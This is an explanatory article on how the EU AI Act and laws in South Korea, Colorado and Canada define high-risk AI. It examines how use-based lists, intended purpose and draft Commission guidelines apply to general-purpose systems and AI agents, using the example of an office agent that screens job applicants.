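# How legal definitions of high-risk AI treat general-purpose systems and AI agents

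## High-risk categories, general-purpose systems and agents

Under several recent laws, a high-risk AI system is one that faces the strictest rules short of a ban because of what people use it for. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies the label to AI in hiring, lending, exam scoring, policing and other listed settings. South Korea's AI Basic Act has an equivalent category, high-impact AI. Colorado wrote a high-risk category into a 2024 statute and replaced it two years later with something narrower. Canada's government proposed a category of high-impact systems in the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which never became law. A company whose product falls into one of these categories takes on extra duties, which range from notifying the people affected (Colorado's current law) to risk management, documentation and human oversight (Europe and Korea). Other AI products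 carry far fewer duties, often none beyond telling people that they are dealing with AI.

All four laws rely on use-based classification, which means that how strictly regulators treat an AI system depends more on its use than on its abilities or its maker. This works well for a program that does one job, but less well for a chat assistant that can do thousands of jobs or for an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions through software tools with little human involvement in each step.

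### Why laws sort AI by use

Software that ranks documents by relevance can sort a firm's supplier catalogues or its job applicants. An error in ranking catalogues wastes a few minutes, but an error in ranking applicants can deprive someone of a job, and that person will probably never learn why. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, similarly justifies having rules by noting that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so they cannot easily tell whether it treated someone unfairly, for example in hiring. *Recital 57* in the Act's preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says hiring systems belong in the high-risk category because they may appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers.

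It can be hard to tell from an AI agent's code alone whether the law treats it as high-risk, because that depends on what the agent is used for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents already on the market into nine types and identifies which EU rules each type triggers. The vast majority share one technical pattern, a language model that calls external tools, but their legal positions differ widely. An agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is high-risk, while one that writes, tests and commits code mostly faces transparency rules under the AI Act. An accounting agent that checks invoices against purchase orders is not high-risk, but the same agent becomes high-risk if someone uses it to assess a person's creditworthiness.

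Classifying AI systems by use also limits the regulatory burden. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding text published for consultation in May, describes the high-risk category as limited and proportionate, covering only systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Without some such filter, a system that sorts a catalogue would need the same paperwork as one that sorts applicants. Applying the filter requires somebody to know what the system is used for.

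### An agent for any office task

Suppose a software vendor sells an AI agent for "any office task" and licenses the agent's language model from a separate developer. The vendor's sales material neither mentions hiring nor rules it out. A recruiter at one of the vendor's customers has 200 applications for a vacancy. The recruiter connects the agent to the firm's mailbox and tells it to read the applications, rank them and send rejections to the low-ranked candidates. The agent completes every step, including sending the rejections.

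The EU classification would be easy if the recruiter had bought a dedicated ranking product, because the European Commission's *Employment* page gives an automated job matching and ranking tool as an example of what the recruitment category covers. For applicants the two cases are the same, since a machine read their letters and rejected them. The vendors' positions differ because only one of them built a product for hiring, while a customer turned the other's product into a hiring tool.

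### Model, system, use and company

A legislature that wants to regulate those 200 applications can attach duties to the model, the system, the use or a company. In ordinary speech, people don't distinguish between these ("regulating ChatGPT" could mean any of them). Much of the difficulty in this area comes from rules that target one of them when the problem arises in another.

The model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, here the language model that the vendor licenses. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of downstream systems or applications, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk level only. The Council and the European Parliament added a separate chapter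 for these models during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. The Act therefore sorts systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

A system is the usable product, which combines the model with an interface, instructions, connections to other software and whatever else a customer needs. A general-purpose AI system is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into something else. The vendor's office agent fits that description. A product can be both general-purpose and high-risk, because the first term describes what a system can do and the second describes what it is for.

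A use is what somebody actually does with a system, such as ranking the applicants for a particular vacancy. The EU's high-risk category mixes system and use a little awkwardly. Its duties attach to the system because of a use, chiefly the one the provider intends (the "intended purpose"). Colorado's 2026 statute is tied more closely to actual use, since its duties depend on whether a technology materially influences a decision about a person.

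These laws apply to companies mainly according to their roles. In EU law, the provider is whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. Anyone who puts a system into service under their own name, including for their own use, is also a provider. The deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. In the example, the developer is the provider of a model, the vendor is the provider of a system, the recruiter's firm is the deployer, and the applicants have none of these roles. A firm can have several roles. If the recruiter's firm had built its own agent for in-house use, it would be both provider and deployer.

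Some rules depend on facts about the company, but these rules do not make a system high-risk. Foreign AI firms without an office in Korea may have to appoint a local representative once they pass certain thresholds. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists these as 1 trillion won in annual revenue (about $662 million), 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million average daily users in the country. In Europe, the AI Office, a body within the Commission, has exclusive power to supervise many systems whose maker also made the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most of the rest.

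### Agents are not a separate category

The EU Act does not define "AI agent". *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry on the European Commission's help-desk site, explains that people use the term colloquially for different kinds of thing, and that agents "are not a separate category of AI under the AI Act". The entry treats the existing definitions as sufficient. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has some form of interface, which makes it an AI system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. If an agent qualifies as high-risk, it is subject to the same duties as any other high-risk system.

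The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system seems to cover agents. Nannini and colleagues say agents are distinctive because they break a goal into sub-tasks, call outside tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each, change things in the world (such as by sending an email or moving money) and adjust the plan based on the results. The Act's definition already allows for "varying levels of autonomy", adaptiveness after deployment and outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues also point out that when an agent is built on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately, with different duties for each provider.

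But meeting the Act's definition of an AI system brings few duties. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe in *Regulating AI Agents* that most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and that many agents will not qualify as high-risk. Their article opens with an agent that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, set to run an office vending machine. The agent chose stock, set prices and managed inventory. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. It was plainly an AI system, but running a vending machine is not among the EU's listed high-risk uses. Similarly, the Commission's answer means that the Act covers the vendor's office agent, but it doesn't settle whether the high-risk obligations apply, which is what the 200 applicants would want to know.

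The Commission describes its own thinking on agents as "only preliminary", and progress has been slow since. In July 2026, legislators added the phrase "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only under an emerging technologies heading in a list of codes that inspection bodies use when applying for official designation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November, members of the Act's advisory forum discussed AI agents as one possible subject for future work.

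### Classification comes first, uses come later

The EU Act borrows its structure from product safety law, under which a manufacturer decides what a product is for, checks it against the requirements for that kind of product, and then sells it. The Commission's draft guidelines therefore make the provider responsible for judging whether its system is intended for a high-risk use, under the supervision of national authorities. Under Korea's law, the question also arises before launch, and the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, advises American firms to work out by then whether they fall under the Korean categories.

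This order of events works for a CV-sorting product, whose use already exists on the day of release, but the office agent's uses mostly emerge later. Gardhouse and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the Act's design: that one can draw a boundary around a system when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility divides cleanly between people in distinct roles. They think these assumptions hold tolerably well for conventional systems but fail easily for agents. They argue that model developers cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once a model is part of a particular agent, with particular tools, in a particular workplace. In the recruiting example, the relevant knowledge is split among three parties. The developer knows how the model behaves in tests but does not know the customer. The vendor knows which tools the agent can call.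 The recruiter knows the vacancy thoroughly but knows almost nothing about how the model tells a strong application from a weak one.

Laws can limit this problem in several ways. Anyone who sells an agent for any office task can guess that some customers will use it to assess job applications, and a law can hold the vendor responsible for that foreseeable use. The Commission's draft guidelines partly do this by counting broad sales language against the provider. The Act also shifts the provider's duties to someone who later gives a system a new, high-risk purpose. A law that attaches duties to the decision itself, as Colorado's now does, can cover a use that nobody foresaw.

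Recruiting, however, is an unusually easy use to foresee. An agent that can operate most of the software a clerk can has an enormous number of possible uses, nearly all of them harmless, and its vendor cannot assess each one before release. If the vendor must treat the product as high-risk because some uses would be, the high-risk category no longer separates risky products from the rest. But applicants lose the protection the category exists to give them if the vendor may ignore those uses because it did not specifically intend any of them.

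### The four regimes and where they stand

| Regime | Category | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI system | In force since 1 August 2024; high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 (listed uses) and 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | High-impact AI | In effect since 22 January 2026; fines generally deferred for at least a year |
| Colorado, 2024 and 2026 laws | High-risk AI system, then automated decision-making technology (ADMT) | 2024 law repealed before it applied; successor due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
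| Canada, AIDA | High-impact system | Bill lapsed in January 2025 |

The EU has two dates because a system can become high-risk in two ways. Its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act, or it may be a product that already needs an independent safety assessment, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Both dates are new. The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. That amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's note. The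 December 2027 date still applied in late November, when Uuk described a Commission consultation on an assessment form that certain deployers will need from that day.

A system already on the market when the delayed high-risk duties begin will generally be exempt from them unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor that releases its office agent in 2026 and keeps rebuilding it, as most vendors do, may well lose the exemption.

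Korea's law is the only one of the four whose main duties already apply. However, the ministry in charge has promised to hold off on investigations and fines during the grace period unless there is serious social harm, such as loss of life.

Colorado's position is the least settled. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement statute on 14 May 2026, after industry complaints about the 2024 law and a federal lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's May 2026 analysis, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, gives 1 January 2027 as the start date unless the court grants xAI an injunction against the new law as well. The statute drops the old duties to manage risk and assess impact. Instead, a firm must tell a person before it uses automated decision-making technology (ADMT) to materially influence a consequential decision about them, and must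 explain an adverse outcome within 30 days. Consequential decisions are those about a person's access to things like work, credit or health care.

AIDA was part of Bill C-27, which the Canadian government introduced in 2022. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, so AIDA never became law.

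## What the lists of high-risk uses contain and how they are changed

The recruiter who let an office agent reject job applicants was using it for employment decisions, which are on the EU, Korean and Colorado lists and were also in Canada's bill. All four lists also cover health care and some decisions about lending or other services. Beyond these areas, they have less in common. For instance, Colorado's list covers a landlord's tenant-scoring tool, but the EU's does not mention housing.

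### The lists side by side

The EU has two lists. Annex III names 25 uses in eight areas. Annex I names 20 product safety laws, which extend the high-risk category to AI that affects the safety of products such as lifts and medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows both lists after the July amendment. Korea's list is in Article 2(4) of its Act. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English version by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives ten areas and a clause that allows more areas. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a summary by another law firm, describes how the covered decisions changed between Colorado's two statutes.

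Canada's bill at first contained no list, because it left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a parliamentary committee amendments that would have added a schedule listing seven classes of use.

| Subject | EU, Annexes I and III | Korea, Article 2(4) | Colorado, 2024 and 2026 | AIDA, November 2023 |
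|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, some task allocation, monitoring | Evaluations such as employment assessments | Employment (both laws) | Hiring, pay, promotion, training, dismissal |
| Money | Personal credit scoring; life and health insurance | Evaluations such as loan assessments | Financial and lending services; insurance (both) | Whether to provide someone a service, and at what cost |
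| Housing | Not listed | Not named | Housing (2024); lease or purchase of a home (2026) | Not named |
| Education | Admission, grading, choice of level, exam monitoring | Student assessment up to secondary school | Enrolment and opportunity (both) | Not named |
| Health | Medical devices; emergency calls and triage | Health services; medical devices | Health care (both) | Health care and emergency services, except medical devices |
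| Public services | Eligibility for essential benefits and services | Public bodies' decisions that affect the public | Essential government services (both); public benefits (2026) | Covered by the class on services |
| Policing and biometrics | Five police uses; remote identification, sensitive categorisation, emotion recognition | Biometric analysis for investigations or arrests | Not listed | Help for law enforcement; identification without consent; reading behaviour or state of mind |
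| Borders | Asylum, visas, risk assessment, identification | Not named | Not listed | Not named |
| Courts and elections | Help for judges; influence on voters | Not named | Legal services (2024 only) | Decisions by courts and tribunals |
| Infrastructure and transport | Safety components in utilities, road traffic and digital infrastructure; vehicles, trains, ships, aircraft | Energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, transport | Not listed | Not named |
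| Other products | Toys, lifts, machinery, radio and pressure equipment, gas appliances and others | Not named | Not listed | Not named |
| Online content | Not listed | Not named | Not listed | Moderation and ranking by platforms and search engines |
| Who can add to it | Commission, within the eight areas of Annex III; legislators for Annex I | Government, by presidential decree | Legislature | Cabinet, by regulation |

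Colorado's list contains only decisions about individuals, so it excludes an AI system that runs a waterworks, however much harm that system could cause. Korea's and the EU's lists both include that kind of physical danger. Only AIDA's list included the moderation and ranking of posts and search results, which affect huge numbers of people in small ways.

The EU's entries are often narrower than the area headings above them. The credit entry covers the creditworthiness of natural persons, so a tool that assesses a company for a business loan is not on the list. The entry also excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The insurance entry covers life and health policies but not car or home insurance. The elections entry covers systems intended to influence how people vote but not software that only organises a campaign's logistics.

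Small differences in wording can determine whether a list of high-risk uses covers tenant scoring. Neither the EU list nor Korea's names housing. A private landlord's tool could still fall under the EU list if it also evaluates applicants' creditworthiness, as many such tools do, but a tool that only predicts noisy behaviour probably could not. Korea's list covers judgments or evaluations with a significant impact on an individual's rights and obligations, and it gives employment and loan assessments only as examples. A Korean regulator could therefore argue that the list already covers tenant scoring, which a European regulator would struggle to do.

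### Regulated products and their safety components

Unlike the other lists, Annex I names laws and relies on them to define the products. Under Article 6(1) of the EU Act, an AI system is high-risk by this route if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the listed laws, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The AI does not have to come inside the product. The European Commission's draft guidelines also count software updates, add-ons and remote services.

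Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it follows official technical standards. The Commission's draft still treats the AI in such products as high-risk, so a manufacturer cannot avoid that classification by skipping the assessment.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the term "safety component", which legislators redefined in July 2026. According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. Under a new paragraph in Article 6, a system is not a safety component if people use it solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance,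 performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

Another new paragraph makes a system a safety component, whatever its purpose, if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A provider therefore still cannot escape the definition just by calling its product a convenience feature. The Commission published its draft guidelines before this amendment, but they already treated purpose and the effect of failure as separate tests, and their examples still help. AI that tunes combustion in a household gas boiler is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if the boiler's design means that a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or a fire. AI that only learns when to switch the heating on is not a safety component, because a fault would leave the household with a cold room or a higher bill. Similarly, a system that times a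 lift's doors may exist for efficiency, but it can injure someone when it fails, whereas a music recommender in a connected toy cannot.

The failure test is an exception to the EU's usual reliance on what the provider intends. The Commission acknowledges in its draft that providers have less control over the result, because the key evidence is the system's architecture and the ways it can fail, rather than the instructions and promotional material used in the purpose test. A similar test would suit agents, whose makers often have no particular use in mind. But the failure test applies only to components of products under the Annex I laws and to critical infrastructure, where Annex III uses the same term, so it does not cover an office agent that sends a payment to the wrong account.

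High-risk products face different requirements depending on which section of Annex I covers them. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. For those in Section B, such as cars, trains and aircraft, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and the EU expects to build the AI requirements into each sector's own rules. The July amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. An AI system that stops an industrial robot when a person steps too close therefore remains high-risk, but most of its maker's duties will come from machinery law.

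### Nine kinds of agent against the EU lists

Nannini and colleagues describe nine types of agent based on what companies use them for, and only then ask which laws apply. This makes the nine types a useful test of what the high-risk lists cover. The table below covers only the high-risk category, not the many other EU laws in their analysis.

| Type of agent | Typical actions | Route into the high-risk category |
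|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and HR | Screens CVs, ranks candidates, drafts rejections | Annex III, employment |
| Health care | Summarises records, suggests diagnoses, monitors patients | Annex I, medical devices |
| Customer service | Answers queries, issues refunds, changes orders | Only as part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Finance and accounting | Checks invoices, triggers payments, reconciles accounts | Only if it assesses creditworthiness |
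| IT operations | Diagnoses faults, restarts and patches systems | Only in critical infrastructure |
| Research | Searches, summarises, writes reports | Only if it feeds into high-risk decisions |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | None given |
| Sales and marketing | Qualifies leads, writes to prospects, runs advertising | None given |
| Personal assistant | Handles email, meetings and travel | None given |

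Of the nine types of agent, only recruitment and health care agents are high-risk in their normal work. Four more can become high-risk through a particular use, and the other three do not become high-risk under this analysis. These are counts of agent types rather than of agents in use, so they don't measure how much of the market is high-risk. That share may well be lower than two in nine, because coding and email are such common jobs for agents.

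Several of these rows are broader than the text of the annexes. For IT operations, Annex III covers only safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure. An agent that can shut off a gas supply could qualify, but one that restarts the gas company's billing server probably would not. Nannini and colleagues themselves qualify the health care row, noting that a clinical agent falls under Annex I if its intended purpose meets the legal definition of a medical device. An agent that only books appointments is unlikely to meet that definition.

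Sales and marketing agents, however, are more exposed to high-risk classification than the table suggests. The employment entry in Annex III expressly includes placing targeted job advertisements, so an agent that runs a shoe company's advertising could become high-risk when the company starts using it to advertise vacancies. An agent that tailors campaign messages to sway voters would fall under the elections entry.

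The vendor's agent for any office task does not fit in any single row. In one morning it might answer a customer, check an invoice, fix a spreadsheet macro and rearrange a meeting, none of which is a listed use, and then screen job applications for the recruiter, which is. Nannini and colleagues' types work better for products that a customer buys for one department than for a product that moves between departments without anyone installing anything new.

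### Harms that the lists leave out

Most entries on these lists cover either institutions judging people, as banks and schools do, or machines and utilities that could injure people if they fail. The EU list also covers elections, and the AIDA list also covers online content. The agents that cannot qualify as high-risk under the EU rules mostly cause harm in other ways.

Financial loss is the most obvious gap. An accounting agent can pay a fraudulent invoice, and a coding agent can delete a customer database or publish software with a security hole. The business and possibly its customers lose money, but nobody has applied for anything or is in physical danger. Even for AI inside regulated products, the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude purely financial loss, reputational harm and minor service problems from endangerment. The vending machine agent that lost over $1,000 would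 be outside the category on this ground too.

The lists also largely omit harm to businesses. A purchasing agent that unfairly rejects a small supplier can do as much damage as a recruitment agent that unfairly rejects an applicant, but the EU's employment, credit and insurance entries concern natural persons, and Colorado's law protects consumers. Harm caused through conversation is another gap. A companion chatbot that deepens a lonely user's depression makes no decision about access to anything, so it matches none of the 25 uses in Annex III, unless perhaps it infers the user's emotions from biometric data such as their voice.

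None of the lists mentions what an agent has permission to do. An email assistant that can only read messages and one that can send and delete them both fall outside the EU's high-risk category. According to Nannini and colleagues, a draft European cybersecurity standard uses an email agent as an example and recommends giving it read-only access. However, the standard supports the duties on high-risk systems, and an ordinary email assistant is not one. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic task is to make an inventory of everything the agent can do, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A list of uses covers the people affected fairly well, but hardly covers the agent's actions or the systems it connects to.

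Other rules fill some of these gaps. Nannini and colleagues point out that most types of agent handle personal data, so the EU's data protection rules apply to them whether or not they are high-risk. Cybersecurity, payment and online platform laws may also apply, depending on the product and the customer. The AI Act's own bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities cover all AI systems, and the AI Office considers them particularly relevant to agents.

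Short lists spare ordinary business software the heaviest paperwork, but the case for leaving out invoicing and coding depends on routine office tasks having low stakes. That was a safe assumption when software suggested a payment and a clerk approved it, but it is weaker when an agent makes the payment itself. The lists give regulators no way to distinguish between these two kinds of software.

### How the EU's lists can change

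Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III without a new law, through a delegated act, which is a form of secondary legislation. Providers must intend the systems for use in one of the annex's eight existing areas, and the systems must pose a risk at least as great as that of systems already on the list. Article 7 sets out eleven criteria for comparing the risks. Several seem well suited to assessing agents, including how autonomously a system acts, whether a human can override it, whether the people affected can opt out, and how easily someone can reverse the outcome.

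For general-purpose agents, the condition that a new use must fall within one of the eight listed areas matters more than the risk criteria. The Commission could plausibly add tenant scoring, since one area is access to essential private services. It could not add coding agents as such, or agents that can spend their owner's money, even if every criterion indicated high risk, because neither belongs to a listed area. The European Parliament and the Council would have to amend the law to add a ninth area. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on whether new areas are needed.

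A delegated act also takes time. The Commission must consult experts from every member state before adopting one. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend by another three, and an objection from either blocks the act. A new entry could therefore take effect within about half a year of adoption, but it would have no practical effect until the high-risk duties start in December 2027. The Commission's power to amend the list lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. The Commission can also remove uses that no longer pose significant risks, provided the removal does not lower the overall level of protection.

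Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III and the list of banned practices need amending. A Portuguese government notice, *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), announced the publication of the Commission's first report under this provision on 5 June, almost two years after the Act entered into force. At the end of July, Annex III contained the same 25 uses that legislators had agreed in 2024.

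Guidance can widen what the list covers without amending it. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, and the draft appeared on 19 May. The Commission plans to keep collecting examples from companies and authorities. An example can settle whether a borderline product falls under an existing entry, at least until a court disagrees, but it cannot create a new entry.

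Annex I is harder to extend. The Commission's draft describes it as exhaustive, so new products can be added only if legislators widen one of the 20 laws or add another law to the list. The July amendment did neither. Besides moving machinery, it required the Commission to specify by August 2027 where the Act's duties can be replaced by equivalent duties in Section A product laws. The Act has therefore recently moved towards regulating products less directly.

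The list of banned practices, by contrast, has grown. The same amendment, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems intended for that purpose and, according to the preamble to the European Union regulation, any system for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. A general-purpose image generator can therefore break the ban even if its provider never intended that use. Legislators can evidently write a rule for general-purpose systems that does not depend on the provider's intentions when the harm is specific enough, but they have not done so for any of the 25 uses in Annex III.

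### How the other lists can change

Korea's government can add areas to its list more freely than the Commission can. The last item in Article 2(4) lets it add, by presidential decree, any other area with a significant impact on human life, physical safety or basic human rights. In CSET's translation, the clause does not require a new area to resemble an existing one, and the National Assembly does not vote on presidential decrees. The government could in principle add software development or payments if it thought the danger to people was serious enough. Adding an area would not make every system in it high-impact, because Korea's definition also requires a potentially significant effect. There is no sign that the government has added an area since the law took effect in January.

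In Colorado, the areas are part of the statute, so changing them takes another statute. The state's attorney general can make rules, but the power Goodwin describes concerns the content of the notices people receive after an adverse decision. The only revision so far dropped legal services from the list and narrowed housing to the lease or purchase of residential property in the state, but the resulting 2026 law may still reach more organisations than the 2024 law did. The 2024 law listed financial and health care decisions but exempted many of the organisations that make them. The 2026 law removes the exemptions for banks and credit unions and narrows the one for health care organisations under federal privacy law. It is therefore harder for a lender's scoring system to be on the list and still escape the duties, as it could under the 2024 law.

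AIDA lapsed before becoming law, but it would have been the easiest of the four to change. The original bill would have let the cabinet write the entire definition by regulation. Critics objected because Parliament would be voting on a law without knowing what it covered. To address this, the 2023 amendments put the seven classes in a schedule, which the cabinet could still have altered by regulation. They also proposed separate duties for general-purpose systems, so the government was not relying on the schedule alone to regulate them.

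Vietnam and Brazil have taken up parts of the same design. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, defines high-risk systems by their potential for significant harm to life, health, lawful rights or national security, and has the prime minister issue a list of them. The executive therefore writes the list from the start, much as in AIDA's first version. Brazil's bill 2338/2023 is closer to the EU model because it lists high-risk purposes, including recruitment and student selection, in the text itself and allows regulators to identify more. The Brazilian Senate passed the bill in December 2024, and it was still before the Chamber of Deputies at the end of 2025.

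## Intended purpose: how EU law decides what a general-purpose system is for

Annex III, the EU's list of high-risk uses, covers systems "intended to be used" for the listed purposes. Recruitment is one of them, but the office agent is not a high-risk system merely because it ranked and rejected 200 applicants. The vendor's duties depend on whether hiring is part of the agent's intended purpose, which the vendor's sales material leaves unclear.

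The Act took the concept of intended purpose from product safety law. *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, published by CEE Legal Matters, points out that the concept fits systems like ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot badly. According to the law firm Heuking (2025), the risk category of a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT depends on its intended use. This is sound, but it doesn't help a vendor whose customers have thousands of uses in mind.

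### How the test works

Article 3(12) of the Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", together with the specific context and conditions of that use. The intention that counts is the one expressed in the provider's instructions for use, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A national authority checking the office agent would therefore read the vendor's manual, website, sales presentations and technical file, and would not need to find out what the vendor's managers privately intended.

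A provider's technical file and website can easily conflict, because a compliance team writes the file for regulators and a sales team writes the website for potential buyers. Article 3(12) does not rank one above the other. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to leave no ambiguity about a system's scope and, if they intend it for several contexts, to describe them.

A system falls under the high-risk list if any one of its intended purposes is on it. For example, the European Commission says that a tool for assessing the credit of both people and companies is covered, although a tool for assessing companies alone is not. So if hiring is one of the office agent's intended uses, the agent is covered even if it has hundreds of harmless uses as well.

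The provider has to settle a system's intended purpose before release, and a high-risk system must meet the requirements from then on. Under paragraph 78 of the draft, a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. An agent that its vendor advertises for ranking job applicants is high-risk even if no customer ever uses it for that. By the same logic, an agent does not become high-risk merely because many customers use it to rank applicants, although a customer who changes a system's purpose may take on the provider's duties.

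In discussing human review in paragraph 70, the European Commission calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" for the uses in Annex III. A vendor therefore cannot take a recruitment agent off the list by requiring a recruiter to approve each rejection, because the approval doesn't change what the agent is for. Human involvement can still help to show that a system qualifies for the minor-task exemption. The Commission adds in paragraph 77 that a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose, "as defined by the provider", does not include a listed use. It notes that two entries, on remote biometric identification and emergency calls, use different wording.

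Under a literal reading of these paragraphs, a system's capabilities, the number of people it affects and the harm it has already caused matter only as evidence of what the provider intended.

### Use and misuse

Article 3(13) of the Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The European Commission stresses that such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Misuse therefore cannot make a system high-risk, even if the provider could easily have predicted it.

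Foreseeable misuse matters once a system is classified as high-risk, because its provider must then include such misuse in its risk management. For example, the maker of a CV-ranking tool meant only for office jobs has to consider that some recruiters will use it to rank applicants for warehouse jobs. The vendor of an office agent outside the high-risk category has no such duty, even if it can predict exactly what the recruiter will do.

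Misuse of the ranking tool is fairly easy to identify, because the manual describes a particular job. Misuse of the office agent is much harder to identify. The vendor offered it for any office task, which includes ranking applications, so it is odd to call the recruiter's request misuse. But it is also odd to say the vendor intended that use if nobody at the company considered its use in hiring.

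### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft addresses this problem for systems with multiple purposes and general-purpose AI systems. An authority applying it would start with the vendor's materials, which here include contracts, terms of service and usage policies, alongside most of the materials in Article 3(12). The authority would then check whether these materials present the system as broadly applicable across contexts and functions, and whether they consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses. If they present the system broadly without such limits, the Commission treats the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, and the system is high-risk.

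The Commission adds that this will be the case "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The system's abilities therefore matter, but only after the provider has failed to set limits. An agent that can read a mailbox, compare documents and send replies can obviously rank job applications. A general-purpose tool that only removes background noise from recordings could not, so vague wording on its provider's website would be less likely to make it high-risk.

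Under paragraph 12, a provider also cannot rely on terms of service that forbid high-risk uses if its overall presentation, examples or product positioning effectively provides for or promotes them. Limits on use must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials.

This seems hard to reconcile with paragraph 77, because a purpose that an authority attributes to a vendor is not obviously one "as defined by the provider". The two are consistent if the vendor's own broad description counts as the definition. A vendor that offers an agent for any office task has described a very large set of uses, including hiring. On that reading, the distinction between use and misuse also holds, because ranking applicants is misuse only if the vendor has excluded it. If the vendor excludes nothing, every foreseeable office task falls within the product's purpose.

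Article 3(12) gives a vendor some basis for disputing this. It refers to the use "as specified" in the provider's information and to the specific context and conditions of use, and a website that never mentions hiring arguably does not specify it as a use. A vendor could also cite a footnote in the recruitment part of the draft, where the European Commission explains that software for evaluating tenders is not high-risk just because it could theoretically evaluate an offer from a self-employed person. But the tender software has a stated, narrower purpose, which the office agent lacks. The footnote also requires that using the software not amount to selecting or excluding the person instead of the proposal, a condition that seems to depend on more than the provider's intentions.

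The guidelines are still a draft, and even after the Commission adopts them, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission's help-desk page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation, with formal adoption to follow. The Commission has promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy. It had not appeared by late November, when Uuk summarized recent news on the Act, so the May draft is the only version available. The draft will probably still carry weight. Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it will need to document its reasons.

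### What paragraph 12 would change

Before the draft appeared, it was unclear whether a provider could keep its agent out of the high-risk category by describing its purpose as one outside Annex III, or whether authorities could set aside that description and consider how people actually use the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues call this question unsettled and cite a 2025 article in German by Rolf Schwartmann and Kai Zenner on regulating general-purpose applications along the value chain. They welcome the draft as "much-needed clarity".

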